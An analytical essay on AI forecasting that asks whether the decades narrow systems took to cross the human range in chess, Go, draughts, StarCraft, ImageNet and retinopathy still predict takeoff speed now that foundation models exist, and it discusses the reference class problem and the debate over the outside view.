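# Whether foundation models changed the reference class for AI crossing the human range

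## The question and the terms it needs

Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the world champion, and Go programs took more than thirty, according to AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI. Forecasters have used such histories to estimate how quickly a general AI, able to do most of the mental work that people do, would go from the ability of an ordinary person to that of the best experts, a transition nobody has yet seen from start to finish. The faster it happens, the less warning people would get between AI that can take over a fair share of human work and AI that outperforms everyone at all of it. But each program in those histories played only one game. Since about 2019, AI researchers have increasingly trained single large models to attempt many tasks, and they disagree about whether the older cases still support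 a forecast.

### Grace's inference

Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long it would take to get from AI of normal human ability to AI of Einstein's ability. A common answer was "not long at all". AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument for this answer, which is that the slowest and sharpest people have almost identical brains, so the human range must be a tiny part of all possible intelligence, and AI development will cross it "in a blink". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended the view behind this argument, placing the village idiot and Einstein very close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), gave the example that if AI reached chimpanzee level in 2030, it might, for all anyone knew, reach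 the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

Grace looked instead at what programs had done. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating gradually better players. Go and poker looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving were harder to measure but also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. She knew of fewer clear cases that took only years, and the most salient were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. She concluded that if narrow AI generally crosses the human range slowly, general AI will probably also take some time to get from minimum-wage competence to at least the competence of an AI researcher. She did not claim much certainty, because the board games were similar enough that they "could easily all be exceptions".

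Extending the conclusion from narrow programs, such as chess programs, to general AI requires further premises. Grace gave two, each in one sentence. The first is that if many narrow skills move through the human range "at different times", combining them probably does not make general performance change much faster. The second is that a more general method need not advance any faster than narrow AI does. The second is more cautious, since Grace said only that she saw no clear reason to expect general methods to advance quickly.

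Suppose ten skills each take twenty years to cross the human range, and a new one enters the range every five years. The first enters in year 0 and the last leaves in year 65, so average ability climbs for sixty-five years although no single skill takes more than twenty. In general, *n* skills that start *g* years apart and take *t* years each will all have crossed after (*n* − 1)*g* + *t* years. The timing premise is about *g* and the speed premise is about *t*. If all ten skills start together, the set crosses in twenty years, the time for one skill. If the starts stay five years apart but each skill takes only two years, the set still needs forty-seven, so general AI crosses the range quickly only if both *g* and *t* are small.

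If skills develop independently and at different rates, an AI that finally has the full human set will already be far past human level on many of them, as Grace noted a few weeks later in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). Alexander considered the same pattern within a single task. Self-driving cars had seemed stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers, and he suggested that they were superhuman at reflexes and subhuman at handling ice or stray animals, with an average somewhere in the middle. He was not satisfied with this explanation because it didn't show why the average should land inside the human range so often.

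### The terms

The *human range* on a task runs from a stated low human level, such as a beginner or an untrained person, to the best humans. In Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), it runs from 30 kyu, the rank of a novice, to at least 9 professional dan. The choice of the lower end matters because much of the distance between a chess beginner and a grandmaster comes from practice. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that general intelligence may differ from games in this respect, since training may affect it less.

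*Traversal time* is the calendar time the field takes to move from the bottom of the human range to the top on one task. For Go, this took more than thirty years. Traversal time covers progress across many programs and teams, not the training of any one program.

A *human baseline* is the test score of a stated group of people, used as the mark for an AI system to pass. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts with doctoral-level knowledge scored 65 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A *crossing* is the first time an AI system scores above a given human baseline. The best model scored 39 percent on GPQA when researchers built the test in late 2023, and within about a year the leading models scored above the experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also places leading models above PhD-level experts on GPQA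 Diamond, a subset of the questions.

A crossing is the date when AI passes one point in the human range. It covers much less than a traversal of the range, though people sometimes confuse the two, because it leaves open when AI passed the beginners and when it will pass the best person alive. That date can also change with the baseline. Experts scored 65 percent on GPQA, or 74 percent if one discounts the errors they later identified themselves.

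A *specialized system* is one that engineers build and train for a single task. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is an example. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines a *foundation model* as one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples include GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

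A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. Grace's reference class consisted mainly of chess, Go, backgammon and poker. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from significant capability to far beyond human ability, and the dispute is about its speed. Authors differ on where takeoff starts and ends. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, while AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a series of milestones that includes the full automation of coding and ends with AI well above the best humans.

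### One model on many tests

Bommasani and colleagues date the start of the foundation-model era to about the end of 2018. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word on some eight million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and tested GPT-2 on many tasks without training it for any of them. The model set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. But it scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reading, compared with over 92 percent for humans, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It also fell short of specialized systems at translation and summarization.

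GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets. They gave it each task as written text, with between zero and about a hundred worked examples, and did not train it further. It sometimes matched or beat systems trained on thousands of examples of the task, but it struggled on some reading-comprehension datasets. By 2023, OpenAI was comparing its model with people who take exams. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's scores on dozens of professional and academic tests, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored at about the 90th percentile of test-takers.

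OpenAI gave the same tests to GPT-3.5, the preceding model. Between the two models, the percentile rose from about the 10th to the 90th on the bar exam, from about the 40th to the 88th on the law-school admission test, and from the low 30s to the 99th or above on the semifinal of the US biology olympiad. OpenAI did no specific training for these exams. It also reran each exam without the questions found in the training data and reported the lower of the two scores. These results challenge the timing premise because one new model improved a whole group of skills in a single release, whereas in Grace's cases separate programs improved different skills on their own schedules.

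Bommasani and colleagues had described the mechanism two years earlier. Machine learning let researchers reuse one learning algorithm across tasks, deep learning let them reuse one network design, and with foundation models they reuse the trained model itself. Any improvement to that model, or defect in it, can therefore affect every task that depends on it at once.

Still, the same list of exams shows that the models did not improve evenly across tasks. Both scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and at about the 54th on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination. On Advanced Placement English Literature, both stayed in the 8th-to-22nd percentile band. The gap between skills shrank but did not disappear. OpenAI was also measuring its own product, and the percentiles compare the models with people who had prepared for the exam, so the 10th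 percentile of bar candidates is far above the bottom of the human range in law.

That one model improves at many tasks together shows the size of *g*, but it is no evidence about *t*, so the speed premise is unaffected. Measuring *t* would require following a general method from the bottom of the human range to the top on particular tasks, and it isn't clear when to start timing. If timing starts when a language model first attempts a test, the times come out short. But machine translation was already partway through the human range when Grace wrote in 2015, and a language model that arrives later and covers the rest has not crossed the whole range by itself. Bommasani and colleagues add that the techniques under foundation models, deep neural networks and self-supervised learning (training on raw data without human labels), had existed for decades.

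Grace left open two possible reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster. One is that hardware drove most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data would drive progress in general AI. The other is that the algorithms people think with gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do.

### Three questions and the possible answers

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate three things that can vary separately. The first is how long AI takes to cross the human range on a single task, which was thirty-odd years for Go. The second is how close together in time AI crosses that range on different tasks, which the paired scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 bear on. The third is how long AI takes to get from the first economically useful tasks to all of them. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines this third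 period as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100 percent. By "readily" he means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. The AI at the endpoint may be one general system or many narrow ones working together.

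The ten invented skills show how different these questions are. With starts five years apart and twenty years per skill, AI has finished two of the ten in year 25 and all ten in year 65, so going from 20 percent to 100 percent takes forty years. If each skill takes two years instead of twenty, that stretch runs from year 7 to year 47, which is still forty years. When every skill takes equally long, the length of the stretch depends only on the spacing of the finishing dates, not on traversal time. Traversal time does matter for real tasks, because some take longer than others and the slow ones finish last. But we can't infer the length of a takeoff directly from the history of chess.

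People do make this inference. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a question posted for discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the breadth of human ability as determining the time between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten human existence. A report on AI timelines hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) cites Grace's post as its example of an argument for slow takeoff. Foundation models have weakened the timing premise that connects her evidence about single tasks to her conclusion about general competence.

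A forecaster could give three answers. The first is that the old cases may still apply. On this view, the distance from novice to master depends on the task and the people who do it, so it remains wide whatever kind of machine has to cover it. The forum question gives this view some support with the claim that, on many tasks, the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best.

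Alternatively, the old cases may still apply, but with less weight. AI Impacts cautioned in its own list of slow crossings that the historical rate is less informative where machine performance improves "in a substantially different way" from before. Its example was AI that improves itself. Training one model for all tasks is arguably another example, but a forecaster who argues this still has to say how much less weight to give the old cases.

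The remaining answer is that the old cases do not apply. Alexander sketched a reason in 2017. Past some critical point, general intelligence might be like the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but then easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He granted that AI progress up to then had looked nothing like this, since every better chess engine had taken a lot of work. Anyone who discards the old cases also needs something to replace them, and the record of foundation models goes back only to about 2018.

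A forecaster can answer the three questions differently. Chess and Go may well be informative about how long AI takes to cross the human range on a hard task, but they provide very little evidence about how closely crossings cluster when tasks share a model, because no two of those programs shared one.

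## Case studies of specialized systems

The figures for chess and Go come from a set of six case studies that AI Impacts published between 2018 and 2020. For each task, the researchers looked for the date when programs reached some low human level and the date when they approached or passed the best human performance on record. The time between these dates was twenty to fifty years for the four games in the set and three years for recognizing objects in photographs. Most of the start dates are poorly supported, because few people recorded how badly the early programs played.

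### How the researchers dated each case

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and AI Impacts does not know how well it played. For the following decades, the case study relies on a chart in Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which combines figures from a Go wiki with guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs tended not to enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. According to the chart, programs were better than human beginners by 1987, but they could have passed that level in any year after 1968.

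The end date rests on two results from 2017. In May, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Three games are too few to show who is stronger, so AI Impacts also used a result from October, when DeepMind presented a new version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. In the Elo system, which converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, 89 percent corresponds to a gap of about 360 points. The October version should therefore have been at least Ke Jie's equal even if the May version was almost 360 points weaker than him and would have won only slightly more than 11 percent of a long series. This assumes that an advantage over another program carries over in full to games against a person. The margin is wide enough that 2017 seems accurate to within a year or so. The start date is uncertain by nineteen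 years, so AI Impacts gives "over thirty years" for Go rather than a single figure. The traversal took forty-nine years if Zobrist's program already played like a beginner.

The evidence for the start date in chess is equally weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on an unsourced diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, in 1957. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range. It sets the end date at 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning a match does not prove a higher rating. In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above Kasparov's 2851 and the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. *A closer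 look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same association's yearly lists and dates the passing of human level to 2005. The crossing took forty-nine years by AI Impacts' dates, or forty if Deep Blue's victory is taken as the end.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) is less strict about matches than the chess study. It ends the crossing in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never won a match against him. By the chess study's standard, the 1994 result shows only that Chinook was close to the best player, and the first indisputable date is 2007, when computer scientists proved how to play the game without losing. The crossing starts in about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. AI Impacts infers that the program played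 at least as well as a beginner, partly because the demonstration reportedly raised IBM's share price. By 1962 the program had beaten a player who later became Connecticut champion, so it was already within the human range, and the crossing took at least thirty-two years. The study's table uses 1961 instead, which gives thirty-three. The central estimate is thirty-eight. Most of the data come from Wikipedia, in which AI Impacts found several discrepancies.

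*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) estimates that AI took about twenty-one years, from 1998 to 2018, to cross the human range in the video game StarCraft. The start date rests on Korzekwa's impression, from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, that someone could have written a program in 1998 that beat a new player. He doesn't name one that did. The start date is for the original StarCraft and its expansion, but the end date is for StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz five games to none in December 2018. Komincz was about thirteenth in that year's world circuit. Many observers objected that AlphaStar controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person can, and Korzekwa mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). Scientific American's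 *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that a later test placed AlphaStar in the top 0.15 percent of some 90,000 European players but still below the very best. The twenty-one years therefore cover only part of the human range.

AI crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that a program sorts into categories, with five guesses per picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) set the beginner's mark at a 19 percent error rate, the median of five people who tried the task. The program AlexNet passed that mark in 2012 with 15.3 percent. The upper mark is 5.1 percent, the error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised the categories, and a Microsoft program passed it in 2015 with 4.5 percent. The annotator labelled 1,500 images, which gives the 5.1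 percent a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the program's lead. But Microsoft had reached 3.6 percent by December of that year, so the crossing still dates to 2015. The start date depends more on the choice of beginner, because the weakest of the five volunteers had a 26 percent error rate, which the winner of the annual ImageNet contest had already matched in 2011.

The sixth study concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, which doctors diagnose from images. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that programs took "around ten years" to go from just below specialist level to slightly above it, but the dates she gives, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. The 1996 algorithm caught 88.4 percent of diseased cases and correctly cleared 83.5 percent of healthy ones,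 while specialists averaged 82 and 95 percent. Google's 2016 algorithm scored 97.5 and 93.4. In between, one system scored 86 and 77 in 2007, and another scored 97 and 59 in 2013. Both have a lower combined score than the 1996 algorithm, although the research teams used different sets of images. Nobody measured beginners, so the case covers only the area around the top of the human range. The result also depends on the patients. In a test described in Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, seven algorithms assessed the same 311,604 images from US veterans. Most did no better than human graders, and the share of disease they caught ranged from 51 to 86 percent.

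| Task | Start mark | End mark | Reported time | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, about 800 Elo | 2006, rating above any human's | about 49 years | 40 years if Deep Blue's win is the end |
| Go | before 1987, above beginners | 2017, above the top-ranked player | over 30 years | up to 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956, probably above beginners | 1994, six draws with the champion | about 38 years | at least 32; up to 51 if the end is 2007 |
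| StarCraft | 1998, above new players | 2018, win over a strong professional | about 21 years | the best players stayed ahead |
| ImageNet | 2012, above the median of five untrained people | 2015, above one practised annotator | 3 years | nobody knows the best human score |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below specialists | late 2016, level with eight specialists | "around ten years" | the study's dates give 20; no beginner mark |

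### What drove the progress

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions at the end of them. The computation required grows rapidly as it looks further ahead. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead leads to 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead leads to a million. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points.

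That number explains much of the half-century. The range from 800 to 2882 is about 2,080 points, which takes between eight and nine tenfold increases in computing power. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38 percent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. At that pace, crossing the whole range would take about sixty years, close to the forty-nine that AI Impacts found. Go programs gained almost the same from each tenfold increase, 246 points, but their computing power doubled about every year after 1990. Over their whole history they improved by 84 points a year, compared with 37.6 for chess programs. If this account is right, traversal time depends on the task and on how fast developers add computing power, and a field that adds it faster will cross the same distance sooner.

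Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess strength to computing power. This probably overstates hardware's contribution, because later programs also had better software and the calculation does not separate the two effects. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a test that separates them, in which a 2013 version of the program Stockfish ran with eight times the computing power, roughly the gain from eight years of progress in processors. The extra computing power closed 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap with the 2021 version, which leaves 50 to 70 percent for better software. Both versions were far above any human, so the shares may have been different inside the human range. In her 2013 report, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware in the areas she studied, which would make hardware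 responsible for between half and two thirds of the total.

Thompson and colleagues also cite a study that concluded a modern chess algorithm would have reached Kasparov's level on one ordinary computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. By the mid-1990s, then, ordinary computers were powerful enough to play at that level but lacked the software.

Programs surpassed the best human players later in Go than in chess. After one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000, so looking ahead helps much less in Go. Positions were also harder to evaluate. Chess programmers could write down much of what makes a position good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists piece values, pawn structure and king safety among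 the features Stockfish used. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on machine learning in games, nobody found rules of this kind that worked in Go, and programs had to learn to evaluate positions from records of human games and later from playing against themselves.

Two changes of method made Go programs much stronger. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating how games continue after it, and a program reached the rank of an advanced amateur on a small board. About a decade later, DeepMind added neural networks that learn which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Computing power also rose. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much against the champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. But computing power explains only 49 percent of the variation in the strength of Go programs.

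When DeepMind brought the method back to chess, its program AlphaZero showed how much a learned evaluation can replace brute search. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, and AlphaZero did not lose any of their hundred games. This makes it less reliable to predict Elo gains from each tenfold increase in computing power, since such predictions hold only while programs use that power in much the same way.

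Unlike the traversals in the games, the ImageNet traversal began with a breakthrough in method. AlexNet, which passed the untrained volunteers in 2012, made deep neural networks the standard method for images, helped by faster graphics processors. Programs then crossed the rest of the measured range with larger and better networks of the same general type. In Go, the comparable breakthrough came near the end of the traversal, after decades with weaker methods. Counting from 2006 would make the Go traversal eleven years long, but by 2006 programs had already been ahead of beginners for at least nineteen years.

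The other studies contain little about causes. In an earlier list of cases, AI Impacts said it did not know whether progress in draughts had been gradual between the first strong program and the last. None of the six studies records how many people worked on a task or how much they spent, though a community of enthusiasts and a company like DeepMind are unlikely to advance at the same speed.

### Calendar time and training time

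All these durations measure calendar time for a whole field, but a single system's training time can be much shorter. Given only the rules, AlphaZero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues report that it outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, and, after eight, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It therefore crossed the human range in Go within eight hours, whereas the field took more than thirty years.

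AlphaZero's training times, measured in hours, understate the computation involved. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the training games, and four hours on 5,000 chips equals more than two years on one chip. The training times also exclude the research behind the algorithm and the chips. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and programs had already beaten human champions at chess, shogi and Go, so AlphaZero was not the first to cross the human range in any of them.

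The calendar time a field takes to cross the human range is usually the right measure of how much warning people get, because they can observe the intermediate programs and react to them. The chess master David Levy saw no point in a formal match against a computer until 1977, when the program Chess 4.5 began to do well. That was twenty years after the first beginner-level program and twenty years before Deep Blue's victory.

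Training time matters more to a developer who wants to know what an unfinished system can do. If a system can go from beginner to champion in one afternoon of training, weekly tests will miss everything in between. Training time also matters for how fast a proven method can take over another task that suits it. Games suit self-play very well, because the rules determine the winner and the computer can play as many games as needed. A task in which each attempt takes months in the real world would not allow so many attempts, however good the algorithm.

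*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* discusses this choice in a footnote. The paper counts from the first system at a minimal level to the first superhuman one, so it does not accept AlphaZero's hours of training as evidence of a fast crossing. But the same footnote concedes that the leap through self-play may be more relevant to forecasts about systems that would transform society. If such a system came from a new method that made its predecessors irrelevant, the years spent on the old methods would be a poor guide to how long the new one takes, though they would still have given people some practice at living with machines of middling ability.

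Even when progress is measured in calendar time, the choice of starting point can greatly change the result. In Slate Star Codex, Alexander pointed out that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to heavily handicapped children to beating everyone, but only six months to get from never having won a professional game to overwhelming world champion. The longer figure is closer to measuring how long AI takes to go from ordinary ability to the best. The shorter one measures something narrower that professionals may care about more, which is how long they stay ahead once a machine has beaten one of them.

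### Tasks that researchers tested only against experts

In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Asher Ellis took up a question from AI Impacts about how long machines had taken to go from the worst human performance to average, and from average to superhuman. He chose poker, image classification, text summarization, visual art and manual dexterity. He ended up mainly comparing the strengths and errors of people and machines instead, largely for practical reasons. Researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so he could not say when they passed beginners or average players. In other tasks, people and machines differed in kind more than in degree.

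It is hard to date when poker programs entered the human range, because programmers tested them almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. For limit Texas hold 'em, a variant with fixed bet sizes, Ellis starts from Loki, a 1997 program that played "better than average", and ends eighteen years later with Cepheus, which in 2015 became the first unbeatable program for that variant. He also describes a program from 1983, ORAC, as apparently better than a first-time player and worse than the top professionals. ORAC played more than one variant and nobody documented its results properly, but if it was already inside the human range, crossing that range took at least thirty-two years.

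The endpoint could also move, because being unbeatable is a much higher standard than being better than the best person. Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, beat a team of six professionals. If Polaris marks the endpoint, the time from above average to the top falls from eighteen years to about ten. Neither endpoint is wrong, but a forecaster who compares the eighteen years with the figure for chess is using a different standard for each game.

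Ellis's other tasks have similar problems. For image classification, he says programs reached beginner level in 2013, average human level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017. He counts an error rate of about 5 percent as average, twice that as beginner level and half that as superhuman. AI Impacts treats the same 5.1 percent as the mark of a trained person, so in 2015 AI had finished crossing the human range by its definition but was only halfway across by Ellis's. A reader of Ellis's study also objected that people wrote the ImageNet labels, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with human judgment, including its mistakes. Ellis mentions research that found about 6 percent of the labels were wrong.

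Ellis dates beginner-level summarization to 2005, based on programs that pick out important sentences from a text, and average human level to 2019, based on a program that writes new ones. The fourteen years between them therefore span two different tasks. He puts programs above average in visual art in 2014 and at superhuman level in 2021, but notes that they still needed human input and that almost no art came from AI alone. He could not give a date for beginner-level dexterity.

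### How the cases came to be in the set

There are only six case studies, and four of them are of games. Games make good case studies because they have clear winners and often long-standing rating systems, so a researcher can put a novice, a champion and a program on one scale. Most human work has no such scale. Chess and Go also attracted decades of research because people regarded them as tests of intelligence, which is one reason a record exists. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the index of the case studies, is still labeled a stub.

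"Beginner" and "best" mean different things in different cases. A chess champion has practised for most of a lifetime, while the ImageNet annotators practised on a few hundred pictures. Nobody competes at sorting photographs, so the human range that AI crossed in three years may be only the lower part of what people could achieve with training. Chess allows a rough check on how much this matters. At 37.6 points a year, programs need about nineteen years to get from 800 to an average player's rating of about 1500, compared with fifty-five to get from 800 to Carlsen's. A shorter human range would account for much of the difference between chess and ImageNet, but not all of it, since nineteen years is still much longer than three.

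Some tasks are missing because AI has not finished crossing the human range on them. AI Impacts' earlier list included physical manipulation, where it judged robots to be in the fumbling and slow part of the human range. The list cites roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that twenty years of work had brought robotic grasping less than one percent of the way to human level. Tasks like this have no crossing time yet, so a table of completed cases leaves them out and its average crossing time is too short.

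Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Tasks that programs master almost at once, such as arithmetic, never become research fields with a history to study. Researchers can also notice a task because progress on it was fast. AI Impacts says it noticed mixed integer programming, a type of optimization in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, only after performance had improved. Nobody has estimated the combined effect, so one cannot simply correct the average upwards or downwards.

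The date of the studies also limits which crossings they could include. A researcher writing in 2020 can include a task that entered the human range in 2012 only if AI crossed it within eight years, whereas chess, which entered in 1957, could have taken up to sixty-three. Completed crossings that began recently will therefore be short even if progress has not sped up. To find out whether newer crossings are faster, a researcher would have to follow all the tasks that entered the human range in a given period, including those that AI has still not finished crossing.

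## When one set of cases can inform another

Anyone who averages the traversal times for chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and ImageNet assumes that these tasks belong in the same reference class. The rounded times are 50, 30, 38, 20 and 3 years, which average about 28 years, or almost 35 without ImageNet. A forecaster in 2012 estimating how long programs would take to match people at sorting photographs could have used the record of board games, which suggested decades. She could also have looked for other tasks on which neural networks had just replaced an older method, but there were hardly any. Programs took three years, and she could not have learned from either record which one to use.

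### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises when people can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. The problem is most obvious for frequentists, who define a probability as how often an outcome occurs within a class of events. Hájek argues that it also affects rival theories, including some versions of the theories that treat probability as a physical tendency or a degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that someone who considers a probability only a degree of belief still has to work out which facts should constrain it.

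Hájek divides the reference class problem in two. The first part is whether an event has a single true probability, and he thinks this part disappears if we treat every probability as conditional. The probability that AI crosses the human range quickly on a task can be one number given that the task is a board game and another given that neural networks suit it, without contradiction. The second part is practical, and it remains because a forecaster has to act on some number and must still choose which condition to use.

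The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The members of a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe the same trade-off for a publisher predicting a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels gives the best statistics but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. Other books by the same author are a more natural comparison, but the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. They suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

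For a language model learning law, the narrowest class would be other language models that have gone from novice to master in a profession, and it has very few members, if any. The class of all AI systems on all tasks has many members, but they have little in common. Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when a case falls into two classes and nobody has statistics for the overlap. For example, a forecaster could have data on board games and on language-model tasks, but none on language models learning board games.

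### The case for using past cases

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the best-known story in favour of forecasting from past cases. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to estimate how long it would take to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had not thought of those teams when he made his own optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

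Kahneman and Tversky called the team's original method the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case. The outside view starts from the results of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers too readily treat problems as unique and neglect statistics from the past. Part of the reason is that a project can fall behind in many ways, each unlikely. A planner who considers them one at a time can dismiss them all, although at least one will probably happen.

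The economist Robin Hanson applied this to technology in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Grace's inference from the history of game programs has the same form.

Kahneman claims less for the method than the story suggests. He calls the accuracy of the forecast in his own case "surely a fluke" and says the outside view indicates the right general range if the forecaster chooses the class properly. He also says the forecaster should start from the class average and adjust it for what she knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1977 that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when researchers will find a cure for leukemia, and that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant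 statistics.

They did offer a partial remedy for cases that seem too different to compare, which is to measure a different quantity. Two development projects may have very different costs but exceed their budgets by similar percentages. Similarly, Go programs improved more than twice as fast per year as chess programs but gained almost the same from each tenfold increase in computing power. A forecaster therefore has better grounds for comparing cases by tenfold increases than by years, though a new method can change the gain from each increase, as AlphaZero did in chess.

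### Tennis with reference classes

Yudkowsky objected to using reference classes to argue about AI in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). A LessWrong commenter had classed the belief in a coming intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, which the commenter said had always been wrong. Hanson had used a class of major changes in growth. Hunter populations doubled every 230,000 years, farming populations doubled every 860, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. From these he extrapolated to a next phase that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the start of human design, which would suggest that any forecast of business as usual is far too conservative. He called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that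 it resembled their class and not the others.

Yudkowsky did not reject the evidence for the outside view. In one experiment he cited, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. He thought past cases were a safe guide here because there are many of them, they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, and roughly the same forces produce the result each time. A few episodes from the history of life and the economy do not meet these conditions, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to stop at an average of them and disregard arguments about how self-improving AI would work.

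Hanson replied under the essay that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He regarded the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. He argued that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and that concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving" needed a track record too. This is a fair reply, because a causal story about a process that nobody has observed can be wrong in as many ways as a badly chosen reference class. Yudkowsky himself expected only weak and vague predictions from such stories.

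The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had begun to use the term for many things besides comparison with a reference class, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas because they sound strange. By his rough guess, only a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. In the rest, people relied on the good reputation of a method they were not using. He did not object to any of these techniques and asked only that people name the one they mean. One commenter replied that the old terms still usefully distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, even if neither kind is better.

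Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, for which the sample can be small and the similarity weak. By that standard, the record of specialized systems falls between the two. It measures the same quantity in every case, unlike comparisons with the origin of life. But it contains half a dozen cases, most of them games, and people disagree about how similar those systems are to a language model.

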